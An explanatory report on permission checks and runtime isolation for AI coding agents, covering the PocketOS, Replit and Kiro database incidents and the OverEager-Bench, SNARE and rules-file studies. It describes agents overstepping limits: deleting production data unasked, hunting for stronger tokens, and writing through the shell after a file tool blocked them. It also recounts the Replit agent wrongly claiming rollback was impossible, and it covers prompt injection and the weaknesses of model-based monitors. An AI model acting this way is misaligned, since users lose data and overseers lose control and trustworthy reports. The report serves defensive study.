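# Permissions and Runtime Isolation for AI Agents That Execute Commands

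## What agents that run commands can reach, and two ways to limit it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI have tools that include a file editor and a shell, the text interface that people and programs use to give commands to an operating system. With a shell, an agent can do most of what its user could do at the keyboard, including installing software, deleting files, pushing code to a shared repository and changing servers in a company's cloud account. A program called the harness supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and applies the product's own checks.

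Two kinds of control can limit an agent that runs commands. Permission-based access control uses rules to allow or refuse an operation according to who requests it and what they request. Runtime isolation uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit what a running process can read, change or contact. The major products include both, often under neighbouring settings, and the two are easy to confuse, but they fail in different ways.

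### A clean-up task

Suppose a developer at an online shop tells an agent to remove staging resources the team no longer uses. Staging is a copy of the shop where developers test changes before customers see them. The agent runs on the developer's laptop and has a shell, the shop's code repository and a cloud token, which is a secret string that the cloud provider accepts as proof that a request comes from the developer. The shop keeps staging and production (the live shop) in one cloud account, and the token allows the agent to list, change and delete resources in both.

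The developer has four idle test servers in mind, but the account also holds the production database of customer orders and a storage bucket named `staging-images`. The live shop has served its product photographs from that bucket since a hurried launch. The laptop also has sensitive files outside the repository folder: the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and an old settings file containing the production database password.

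An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or contact, directly or through credentials it holds or finds. Here it includes the bucket, the order database, the keys and the password, although the request mentions none of them. Reach also extends in ways users may not expect. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that under all three, a process can read the environment variables of the same user's other processes, which often hold API keys. In all 45 runs where an agent started a sub-agent to do part of its work, the sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could.

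### From tool call to effect

The model only produces text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns this text into action in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and related agents. The harness puts its standing instructions and the user's request into a list of messages and sends the list to the model. The model returns a structured response, from which the harness extracts a tool name and arguments. The harness runs the tool, appends the output to the list and calls the model again, until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its step limit.

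In the clean-up task, the deletion of one server takes this route:

1. The model returns a call to the shell tool, with a command that deletes the server `staging-test-1`.
2. The harness compares the call with its rules. It runs the command, refuses it, or stops to ask the developer.
3. The operating system starts the command as a process under the developer's user account. The process can open any file that this account can open, unless a sandbox confines it.
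4. The process reads the cloud token and sends it to the provider with the deletion request. If the token is valid and carries the right to delete, the provider deletes the server.

Neither the operating system nor the cloud provider receives the developer's original request or information about what led the model to issue the command. Li and colleagues stress that whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the machine's user, whether it follows instructions from that user, a web page or a downloaded extension. They checked whether agents have counterparts to 116 protection and management mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Eleven had a counterpart that works in essentially the same way, and 65 had none. Most of these judgments are based on documentation and argument; experiments support 25 of the 116.

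The harness has the request and the command but may not see what the command does. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives an example from its tests. An attacker supplies a tool named `validate_patch`, which checks a code change as advertised but also silently deletes `/etc/gshadow`, a Linux system file that holds group passwords. The tool call and its output both look harmless. The deletion shows only in the system calls, which are the requests a process makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection. Two defences that judged only the prompt and the tool calls let the deletion through. Another avoided it by refusing 31 of 39 harmless calls, so the agent never reached the malicious tool. A monitor that watched system events correctly flagged the deletion, but only after the file was gone.

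Timing matters even more when a command affects something outside the agent's machine. *Kairos* (2026) points out that an effect on an outside party becomes irreversible as soon as the machine sends it, whereas a system can hold changes to local state in a staging area and discard them. The developer can restore a source file from the repository's history, but can recover the order database only if somebody backed it up and the agent's token could not delete the backup.

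### Who is asking, and what they may do

When the deletion request arrives, the provider verifies who is asking (authentication) and checks what that party may do (authorisation). The usual vocabulary goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder. In that vocabulary, to authorise is to grant a principal access to something. A principal is the entity that holds the authorisations, and therefore the one that a system can hold accountable.

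In the clean-up task the principal is the developer. The provider correctly verifies the token and finds that the developer may delete servers, but neither check considers the agent. The agent has no principal of its own, as Li and colleagues observe, so the provider's log will record its deletions under the developer's name. If text in some file has steered the agent, this is an old problem in computer security called the confused deputy, in which a program uses one party's authority to do what another party wants. A separate identity for the agent would help distinguish its actions from the developer's in the log, and OAuth scopes, which are labels in a token that name what its holder may do, can narrow the agent's authority.

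### Permitted and intended actions

A deletion can be authorised in this technical sense even if the developer did not want it. An action is permitted if it passes every technical permission check, and intended if the user asked for it or would approve it if asked. Deleting `staging-test-1` is both. Deleting `staging-images` is permitted, since the token allows it, but not intended, since the developer would strongly object.

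Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, turn the distinction into a definition that a program can test. Let *A* be the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and let *S* be a list, fixed in advance, of sensitive places such as the folder of SSH keys. An operation *op* is overeager if

*op* ∉ *A*, and (*op* changes the state of the system, or *op* reads something in *S*).

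Looking through ordinary files does not count, and neither does a plan that the agent never carries out. The agent's motive does not matter either, so a deletion counts whether it came from a misunderstanding or from overeagerness.

One of their scenarios resembles the staging task on a smaller scale. The prompt asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files: two junk files, two project files, and `.env.old`, the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of four agent products deleted the credentials. In a further comparison, they gave Claude Code pairs of prompts that were identical except that one included a statement of what the user had consented to. The agent overstepped in 17.1 percent of the paired scenarios without the statement and in none with it. The tests ran with the permission gate off and used models from the first half of 2026, so the figure measures how often an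 agent of that period would overstep when nothing blocked its actions. The result also suggests that overstepping depends heavily on whether the prompt states what the user has consented to, which people seldom write down and the developer in the staging example did not.

Better rules could close only part of the gap between what an agent is permitted to do and what it is meant to do. A rule can name a resource, its type or a label on it, but it cannot identify resources that are "no longer in use", because that depends on the shop's work and nobody has recorded it in the cloud account. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for agent policies with a mathematically verified checker, notes that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy. The benchmark in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests behaviour in this gap by leaving the unauthorised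 action technically possible and checking whether the agent refrains.

### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous, and any of them could apply in the clean-up task.

The agent may be overeager, pursuing the right goal through steps the user would not approve. For instance, when the token fails on one server, it may search for another credential and use the password it finds in the old settings file. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as assuming that `staging-images` holds test data because of its name. Prompt injection, which is text planted in a file, web page or tool result, may redirect it. For example, a README in a third-party package could contain an instruction to upload the SSH keys "for verification". Or the model may be misaligned and pursue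 a goal of its own, perhaps by creating a spare access key for later use. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it was not seeing such misalignment in practice, though it tests each new model for it.

The causes call for different remedies in the model. A filter that looks for planted instructions won't catch an overeager agent, whose reasoning reads like ordinary problem-solving, with no hostility. The cause matters much less for controls outside the model, because the harmful command is the same whatever led to it. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, argues that a perfectly aligned model can still do damage if the system around it allows the action, and that an attacker who has taken over the model gains nothing if the system blocks the action. The second claim holds only for actions the system does block, and a system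 that checks only permissions won't block a harmful action that is permitted.

### Two controls, two questions

A permission check determines whether a party may perform a particular operation on an object. Isolation determines which objects a process can reach in the first place. Saltzer and Schroeder suggest picturing a wall around every object worth protecting, with a door in it and a guard who knows which users to let in. The guard performs the permission check, and the wall provides the isolation. Some objects can be walled off completely, with no door, because no process inside the isolated environment needs to reach them.

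OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for Codex, gives the two separate names. The sandbox is an environment with runtime isolation where the agent's commands run, and it sets the technical boundary. An approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing that boundary. Programs that Codex starts, such as a package manager or a test runner, inherit the boundary.

Claude Code also offers both. In manual mode, it asks before its file tools touch anything outside the project folder. Anthropic warns that this boundary is only a prompt, so a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. This is because there are two paths to the user's files, which a guide from the University of Vermont describes. One is through the built-in file tools, which run inside Claude Code itself, and the other is through the shell and any processes it starts.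 According to UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, a rule that denies the file-reading tool access to the SSH keys does not stop the command `cat` from printing the same keys in the shell. To restrict shell commands, users can switch on a sandbox. As Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains, the user defines which files and network domains commands can touch, and the operating system enforces those limits on every command and its child processes.

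For the clean-up task, isolation could put the agent's shell in an environment that contains the repository and nothing else from the laptop. No command the agent ran there could then reach the SSH keys or the database password. Isolation would not make the bucket safer, because the task needs the token and a connection to the provider, where permissions determine what the token can do. A permission rule at the provider could also protect the order database from this token, but it would not protect the keys on the laptop.

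Some systems combine permissions and isolation. Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer intercepts system calls before they take effect, at the level where isolation usually works, but it uses a language model to judge whether a call is safe and necessary for the task, which is a permission decision. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs and permission models against each other on a shared benchmark, which makes it hard to establish how the two compare in strength.

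### The reference monitor

The reference monitor, a computer security concept dating from 1972, provides a standard for judging both kinds of control. It is a mechanism that checks every access by a program to a protected object. Programs must be unable to bypass it or alter it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test in full. Saltzer and Schroeder call the first condition, that no access bypasses the check, complete mediation. They add that a system which remembers the result of an earlier check must update it when the authority changes. The same caution applies when a developer clicks "always allow" during one task and then moves on to another.

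Rules in the prompt meet none of these conditions. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction such as "please stay in this directory". The model may not follow it, planted text in the same input can override it, and nobody can verify beforehand how a neural network will respond. A check outside the model can meet the conditions, but only for the routes it covers. When Li and colleagues tested Gemini CLI with approval prompts switched off, its file tool still blocked writes outside the project folder, but its shell allowed them. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

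None of those runs required a hostile agent. The model received a refusal as an ordinary tool result and tried another tool. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) concludes more generally that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, and that isolation provides this. A permission check therefore depends on isolation to block other routes to the same action.

Tampering is a problem for monitors that are themselves language models. Li and colleagues found that the model-based reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI both read the text of the action they judge, which the agent writes. They did not try to deceive the reviewers, so they identified a weakness in the design but did not measure how often it causes failures. They grade a sandbox on the host machine as meeting all three conditions, but they test the third by whether people can check the policy in advance. That is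 easier to meet than showing that the code enforcing the policy has no faults, and sandbox software has had faults.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a single agent action can set off effects across tools, other agents and outside services. No single machine handles all of that traffic. In the clean-up task, even a thorough monitor on the laptop covers only what leaves the laptop, but the cloud token works from any machine that has a copy. If the agent pastes the token into a public file, anyone who copies it gains the same rights. The only check that every request to the order database must pass is the provider's own, and that check relies on the token.

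## Are valid permissions enough? What authorised agents have done

An agent with valid access can still do things that its user never asked for and would have refused. This happened in three production incidents in 2025 and 2026. None involved an attacker, and each time the receiving system treated the destructive request as legitimate. The companies' accounts differ from other reports on several points, including whether the agent or the permissions were at fault.

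### PocketOS: a token for domain names deletes a database

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, which ran on the cloud platform Railway. The agent was Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. Two people involved have described the event. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, wrote as founder of PocketOS about 30 hours after the deletion. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote for Railway once it had recovered the data. Together they give this sequence:

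1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it met a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domain names.
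4. It sent one request to Railway's API, containing the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier.
5. Railway verified the token, found that it carried the right to delete, and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held production data.

By Crane's count, the deletion took nine seconds. The backups disappeared along with the volume, and the newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane says this happened because Railway kept the backups inside the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard, but that Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site. Railway eventually restored everything. In the meantime, renters were arriving at the counter and PocketOS's customers had no record of who they were. Crane spent a day rebuilding bookings from payment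 histories, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether environments shared the volume. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause because the model generated it afterwards, not from a record of what produced the action. It does fit the known sequence, in which the agent was overeager (it deleted something without being asked) and was mistaken about what the deletion would affect.

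Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, but Abdelwahab contradicts part of this. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and users could limit a project token to a single environment. The PocketOS token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Railway has since added a delay to deletions made through its API.

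A token limited to staging would have stopped the agent, assuming that Railway counted the volume as part of production. But PocketOS had created this token to manage domain names, which a live business has in production. All the levels that Abdelwahab lists for these tokens limit where a token works, not what it may do there. A token limited to production could have done the domain work and still deleted the database. Only a token that could change domain names and nothing else would have reliably prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions of this kind for Railway's OAuth support, which is designed for third-party applications acting on a user's behalf.

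### Replit: one database for testing and for customers

Replit is an online service where people build applications by describing them to an agent. On 18 July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, posted that the agent had deleted the entire database of an application he was building there. It did so during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the code. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* adds that Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The application was a demonstration, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, but it held real data.

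Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post on 20 July that a Replit agent "in development deleted data from the production database" (reproduced in SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up*, 2025). He called this unacceptable and said that Replit had started to separate development and production databases automatically. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reports that his post also mentioned backups and a one-click restore. The agent had wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work.

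Replit was using the same database for previews, tests and live data, as heise online explains. It therefore could not let the agent write to development data while blocking writes to production data. Replit could have forbidden all deletions, but that would also have blocked ordinary development work such as clearing out test records. It had to split the database before it could set separate write permissions for development and production.

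Even with a single database, the deletion would have failed if the platform had a switch that removed the agent's write access during the freeze. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent kept all its access throughout.

According to Replit's *Production databases*, the agent cannot currently modify the production database directly. But when a user publishes the application, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the production one, including deleted columns and tables. If the agent wrongly deletes a table in development, publishing can therefore delete it in production too, although the user has a chance to notice before that happens.

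### Kiro: a disputed cause

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a disruption that the Financial Times linked to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. They said a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours.

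Amazon rejected this account in a public statement, blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It said the interruption was brief and affected one service, a tool for analysing cloud costs, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the event. It added that the same misconfigured role could have caused the problem with any developer tool or a manual action. In The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, a spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, and that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down By Its AI*.

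The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Amazon sells both the agent and the cloud service, so neither account is disinterested. They conflict on how serious the event was and whether there was a second one. They are easier to reconcile on the cause than Amazon's wording suggests, because an agent can choose a destructive step and an overly broad role can permit it, in which case both are causes.

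If Amazon is right about the role, a correctly configured one would have prevented the disruption. But besides correcting the role, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, so a second person now has to consider requests that may be valid under the permission rules.

### Were these simply permission errors?

Amazon's defence is that somebody set the permissions wrongly, and that permissions as such did not fail. This is the natural reply to all three incidents, and it has considerable merit. In each incident, a specific technical restriction would have blocked the destructive request. The faults also did not depend on AI. Abdelwahab notes that Railway's API treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from an automated deployment script, and a carelessly written script or a tired engineer could have deleted the same volume.

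The reply is less convincing as advice for the future, because it assumes that people know what their permissions allow. Crane's team did not know that a token for domain names could delete a database. SaaStr admits it never imagined that the preview and development databases were the same. At AWS, the role had broader permissions than expected. Excess permissions can be harmless for years if nothing uses them. An agent is more likely to use them, because when a step fails it looks for another way to reach its goal. The PocketOS token did no damage until an agent went looking for a credential and found it in a file.

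Even a correct permission can allow unintended actions. If PocketOS had stored a token that worked only in staging, the agent could still have deleted a staging volume, which nobody wanted either. The loss would have been far smaller, which is a strong argument for narrow permissions. A staging-only token could do more harm at the online shop from the previous section. It would protect the order database, but if the shop's cloud account classes `staging-images` as a staging resource, the token could delete that bucket, which holds the live shop's photographs.

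The shop could go further and issue a token that can delete four named servers and nothing else. But somebody would first have to work out which servers are idle, which is most of the job the developer wanted the agent to do.

So the defence holds for the scale of the damage in these incidents but does not show that a well-configured agent will do only what its user wants. The incidents also do not show how often agents overstep. Crane's post lists further complaints about Cursor, including one about an agent that acknowledged the instruction "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and then ran more commands, and one about an agent that deleted a user's dissertation. Such lists leave out the failures nobody reported and the many runs in which an agent with the same access did nothing wrong. To measure the rate, researchers have to run agents many times under known conditions.

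### OverEager-Bench

Qu and colleagues based their benchmark, OverEager-Bench, on the definition of an overeager operation in the previous section. They ran its 500 scenarios about 7,500 times in total, using six underlying models and four products: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They switched off the products' permission gates.

Every scenario includes traps so that a program can decide whether a run was overeager. A trap is a fixed test on the run's records, such as whether a particular file is missing at the end. One channel records shell commands, and a second records the product's own event stream, which covers the built-in file tools. The program also compares the files before and after the run. If at least one trap fires, the run counts as overeager.

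Before admitting a scenario, Qu and colleagues checked that it could distinguish careful behaviour from careless behaviour. They wrote three scripted ways of playing it: cautious, moderate and overeager. If *T* is the set of traps that a script sets off, the scenario had to satisfy

*T*(cautious) ⊆ *T*(moderate) ⊆ *T*(overeager), with *T*(cautious) strictly smaller than *T*(overeager).

A separate check ensured that an agent could complete the task without setting off any trap, so no agent had to overstep to complete it.

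A person then re-examined 50 runs. The program had flagged every run that this person judged overeager, but about a quarter of the runs it flagged were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, in which a file changes after it is checked but before it is used. This type was among the most frequent sources of overeager verdicts in most of the tests, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high.

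Claude Code's rise from 0.0 to 17.1 percent, in the comparison of prompts with and without a statement of consent, was measured with GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The rate rose from 3.9 to 15.8 percent with Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9 to 21.1 percent with a model from MiniMax. These comparisons used 76 hand-picked scenarios. When the researchers varied the wording, the files and other features at the same time, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. A clear statement of scope can be written in one sentence and probably helps, but it is not a reliable way to eliminate overstepping.

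The harness made a larger difference. Overstepping rates ranged from 5.4 to 27.7 percent across three shared models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which Qu and colleagues class as permissive. In OpenHands, which they class as a harness that asks before it continues, the rates ranged from 0.2 to 4.5 percent. The same model, Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1 percent inside OpenHands. OpenHands runs also completed 74.8 percent of the tasks, against 69.9 to 73.5 percent for the other three, so the lower rates did not come from doing less of the work. However, OpenHands' overstepping rates leave out runs that timed out.

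### SNARE and the share of the harness

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, supports the conclusion that the harness matters but reverses the ranking. It tested the same four products with five models each, running each combination 500 times. Of these 10,000 runs, 19.51 percent were overeager. The rate ranged from 4.8 percent for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2 percent for OpenHands with GLM-5.

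In one scenario, the user asks the agent only to move a database to a new structure. A settings file in the folder contains the production password. All four products copied the password into files on disk, although the script could have referred to it by variable name. The task succeeded, but anyone who later received those files would also have the password.

To find out where the differences between the combinations came from, the team fitted a statistical model to the overeager rate *p* of each harness *i* with each model *j*:

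logit(*p*ᵢⱼ) = *μ* + *α*ᵢ + *β*ⱼ + *γ*ᵢⱼ

Here *μ* is a baseline, *α* is the effect of the harness, *β* is the effect of the model, and *γ* is their interaction, the amount by which a particular combination differs from the sum of the separate effects. The logit function converts a rate to a scale with no upper or lower limit, so that effects can be added. The harness accounted for 56.1 percent of the explained variation, the model for 20.8 percent and their interaction for 23.1 percent. The interaction is clear with GLM-5, which overstepped in 8 percent of runs inside Claude Code and 57.2 percent inside OpenHands.

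OpenHands is a major reason the harness's share is so large. It averaged 36.2 percent, while the other three were between 11.2 and 16.1 percent. In OverEager-Bench, OpenHands had been the most restrained of the four.

| Harness | OverEager-Bench: range over three models | SNARE: average over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.8–27.7% | 14.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4–13.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0–13.1% | 11.2% |
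| OpenHands | 0.2–4.5% | 36.2% |

The main reason is probably the scoring. OverEager-Bench counts a run only if it triggers a trap that the designers wrote for that scenario. SNARE also counts any run that adds or removes files anywhere without being asked. This rule catches damage that the designers did not foresee, such as the quiet removal of a configuration file, but it also catches harmless leftovers. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that it flags changes the user would have accepted. A company should therefore not choose between products based on either ranking until it has checked which of the counted actions would matter to it.

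### Why these are not rates for everyday use

Both benchmarks consist entirely of scenarios with something in reach that the agent ought to leave alone, so their results don't show that one in five everyday coding tasks ends with an unauthorised action. OverEager-Bench excludes every candidate scenario in which a reckless agent would have done no more harm than a careful one. Many ordinary tasks would fail that test because they offer no opportunity for harm.

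SNARE goes further by searching for failures. It sorts its scenarios into 120 groups by the type of overstepping and the way the user expresses consent. After each round it updates its estimate of how often the agent fails in each group, then sends more runs to the groups with high estimates, within a minimum and maximum for each type. It also adds pressure by, for example, putting a note of urgency before the request, claiming that the message comes from a senior executive, or placing tempting files in the folder. One addition tells the agent to "feel free to clean up anything else", so some of the extra deletions that follow could reasonably count as authorised. On the 12 combinations that both benchmarks cover, the average rate was 22.1 percent for SNARE and 9.8 percent for OverEager-Bench. The SNARE researchers call their figures elicitation rates, meaning that they measure how often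 the method can provoke overstepping.

The rate at which an agent oversteps in everyday use is *q* × *r*, where *q* is the share of ordinary tasks that put something harmful within easy reach and *r* is how often the agent oversteps on those tasks. The benchmarks estimate *r* for their own kinds of scenarios, but not *q*. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 50 contains such an opportunity and that the agent takes it 10.8 percent of the time, the average across OverEager-Bench. The agent would then overstep in about one task in 460. A developer who gave it 20 tasks a day would see this roughly once a month, and most cases would be much less serious than a lost database.

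The benchmarks are more useful for comparisons under fixed conditions, such as the same model in two harnesses or the same prompt with and without a statement of scope. They also show that an agent can overstep without an attacker or a faulty permission. In OverEager-Bench's tidying scenario, the agent's task requires permission to delete files in a folder, and that permission covers both the junk and the only copy of the credentials.

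### A rules file and a gate

Many teams try to prevent such behaviour with a rules file, which contains written instructions that the agent reads when it starts work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026) compared a 278-word rules file with an enforced limit, using four agents. Three of the agents also faced situations designed to tempt them across a boundary. These three were Claude Code with Opus 5.5, Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol, and the open-source agent OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Dhuri switched off the vendors' permission prompts, so the results do not show what those prompts would have stopped.

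The agents faced four kinds of temptation. In the first, the approved route to a service rejected the agent's request, but an old route marked "do not use" would have worked. In the second, which resembled the PocketOS incident on a smaller scale, the agent's own token had expired or belonged to the wrong environment, a file the task did not need contained a more powerful token, and the documentation described a destructive administrative command. The third was a planted instruction to send the agent's token to a particular address, and the fourth was a recommendation to install an invented software package.

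For the first three, Dhuri placed a gate between the agent and a mock service. The gate, a simple filter with no language model, compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden routes, blocked any match and logged the attempt. The agents tried to cross a boundary in five of the 90 runs behind the gate, three without a rules file and two with one. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests made in them. Claude Code and Codex CLI made no forbidden requests in their 60 runs.

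The number of attempts is low compared with the benchmarks, but the studies count different things. Dhuri's count of five covers only runs in which the agent sent a request to a route on the list. In the scenarios with the powerful token, OpenCode sent that token to the mock service in nine of its 15 runs, usually without calling the destructive command. Under OverEager-Bench's definition, taking an unauthorised credential from a sensitive place would be overeager in itself. The newer models may also have reduced the number of attempts, but the tasks differ too much from those in the benchmarks to show this.

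Without the gate, agents given a neutral text instead of the rules file sent the same kinds of forbidden requests to the mock service in seven of 45 runs. The service rejected the requests in three of those seven. Dhuri had planned to compare agents with and without the rules file when no gate was in place, but a script error meant that both groups ran only behind the gate. With three attempts in one group and two in the other, the study cannot establish whether the file makes agents less likely to try.

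### What written instructions can and cannot do

A written instruction only changes how likely the model is to make a request, whereas a gate blocks every request on its list, however the model interprets its instructions. In one OpenCode run, the rules file required confirmation from a second person before any destructive call, but the agent still sent seven requests to the destructive route, one of them with an administrator's token from a backup file. The agent cited the rule in its final message, but the mock data survived because the gate blocked the requests.

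Agents can also interpret the same instruction differently. To make repeated requests safe, a line in Dhuri's rules file called for a special key with each request that a client might retry. Codex CLI applied this to parts of the program where the task had not asked for it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. With the same file, the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri grants that Codex CLI's stricter reading was defensible.

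The PocketOS agent's rules had the opposite problem, because their wording was too narrow. The rule it quoted afterwards prohibited destructive git (version-control) commands unless the user requested them. A person would infer that they shouldn't delete a database unasked either, but the rule does not mention cloud storage. Lemkin's instructions to the Replit agent left less room for interpretation, and he repeated them eleven times in capital letters, but they did not restrict the agent's access to the database.

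Instructions can still help, because they can express limits that nobody has translated into a list of routes or resources. In one of Dhuri's comparisons, they may have prevented something the gate allowed. The gate checked where a request was going but not which token came with it. Without the rules file, OpenCode used the powerful token in all five of its runs in that scenario, and the gate let those requests through because they went to permitted routes. With the file, which prohibited agents from using any credential they had not received for the task, the token did not reach the service in any of five runs, although the agent tried once, in the run with the seven blocked requests. Dhuri says that five runs on each side are too few to prove an effect. To make the restriction dependable, the service would have to reject the powerful token for this task, or the agent's environment would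 have to leave out the file that contains it.

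## Giving the agent an identity and limited credentials

A cloud provider can apply separate rules to an agent only if it can tell the agent's requests from everyone else's. The agent therefore needs an identity, which is a name that other systems can verify, and credentials that prove it. In the clean-up task, the agent has neither and uses the developer's token.

### Whose name the agent acts under

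A team has three main choices. It can let the agent use a person's login, as the developer did. It can give the agent a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person and which several scripts and agents often share. Or it can register the agent under its own identity and let the developer delegate some rights to it.

| Arrangement | What the log shows | How to cut the agent off | What one error can affect |
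|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | The developer's name on every action | Revoke the developer's token, which also stops the developer's other tools | Everything the developer can change |
| Shared service account | The account's name, but not which program or person was behind the request | Replace the shared secret, which interrupts every program that uses it | Everything that any of those programs needs |
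| Own identity, delegated rights | The agent and the developer | Disable that agent alone | What the developer delegated |

*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that it has quickly become common for people to give agents their personal and company logins. It objects to this because shared credentials leave gaps in accountability.

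A separate identity does not by itself limit what the agent can do. If the shop registers its agent and then makes it an administrator of the cloud account, the log will be clearer, but the agent can still delete the order database.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, describes how to set up such an identity. It treats the agent as a workload, meaning a running program that has to identify itself to other systems. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, for example `spiffe://shop.example/agents/cleanup`. A provisioning service checks evidence about the program, such as where it is running and whether anyone has altered its software, and then issues a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key. The agent proves its identity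 by showing that it holds the key. The draft calls static API keys an antipattern because they are not tied to any holder and usually last a long time.

These checks verify the program but not the instructions it is following. An agent redirected by planted text still passes, because it is the same program on the same machine. The checks are also harder to set up on a laptop. NIST notes that agents running under a local user account can impersonate the user and are hard to track in a central register.

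### How OAuth gives an agent access

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without revealing the password. An authorisation server handles the login and issues tokens. The harness is the client that requests them, and the cloud provider's API is the service that accepts them. If the shop's provider supports OAuth for this purpose, the agent gets access as follows:

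1. The harness opens the developer's browser at the authorisation server. Its request includes its client identifier, the OAuth scopes it wants, and a hash of a random secret it has just generated.
2. The developer logs in, reads which access the harness wants, and consents. The password goes only to the authorisation server.
3. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the harness with an authorisation code, which works once and soon expires.
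4. The harness sends the code and the random secret to the authorisation server, and proves its own identity. The server compares the secret with the earlier hash, so a thief who has only the code cannot use it.
5. The server returns an access token and, in many cases, a refresh token.
6. The harness attaches the access token to each request. The provider checks who issued the token, when it expires, which service it is for (its audience), and whether it permits the operation.
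7. When the access token expires, the harness uses the refresh token to get a new one, without asking the developer again.

Kasselman and colleagues describe a shorter process for an agent that runs on a schedule with no user present. The agent authenticates with its own credentials and receives a token in its own name.

The developer consents in the second step, before the agent has looked at any servers. The consent screen can therefore mention managing servers in general, but not the four servers the agent will later try to delete.

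### Narrowing a token

A token's scopes limit what the agent can do with it, and its audience limits which services should accept it. An extension called resource indicators (RFC 8707) lets the client name the intended service by its web address when it requests the token. The authorisation server can then write that address into the token, and other services should reject it. If the agent gets a token for a log-search service and that service is malicious, the service cannot use the token at the cloud provider. But if a token intended for the cloud provider leaks, a thief can usually still use it there.

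A request that combines several scopes and services can grant more than the user meant. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, explain that such a request asks for every scope at every service. If *S* is the set of scopes and *T* the set of target services, the requested rights are

*S* × *T* = {(*s*, *t*) : *s* ∈ *S*, *t* ∈ *T*}.

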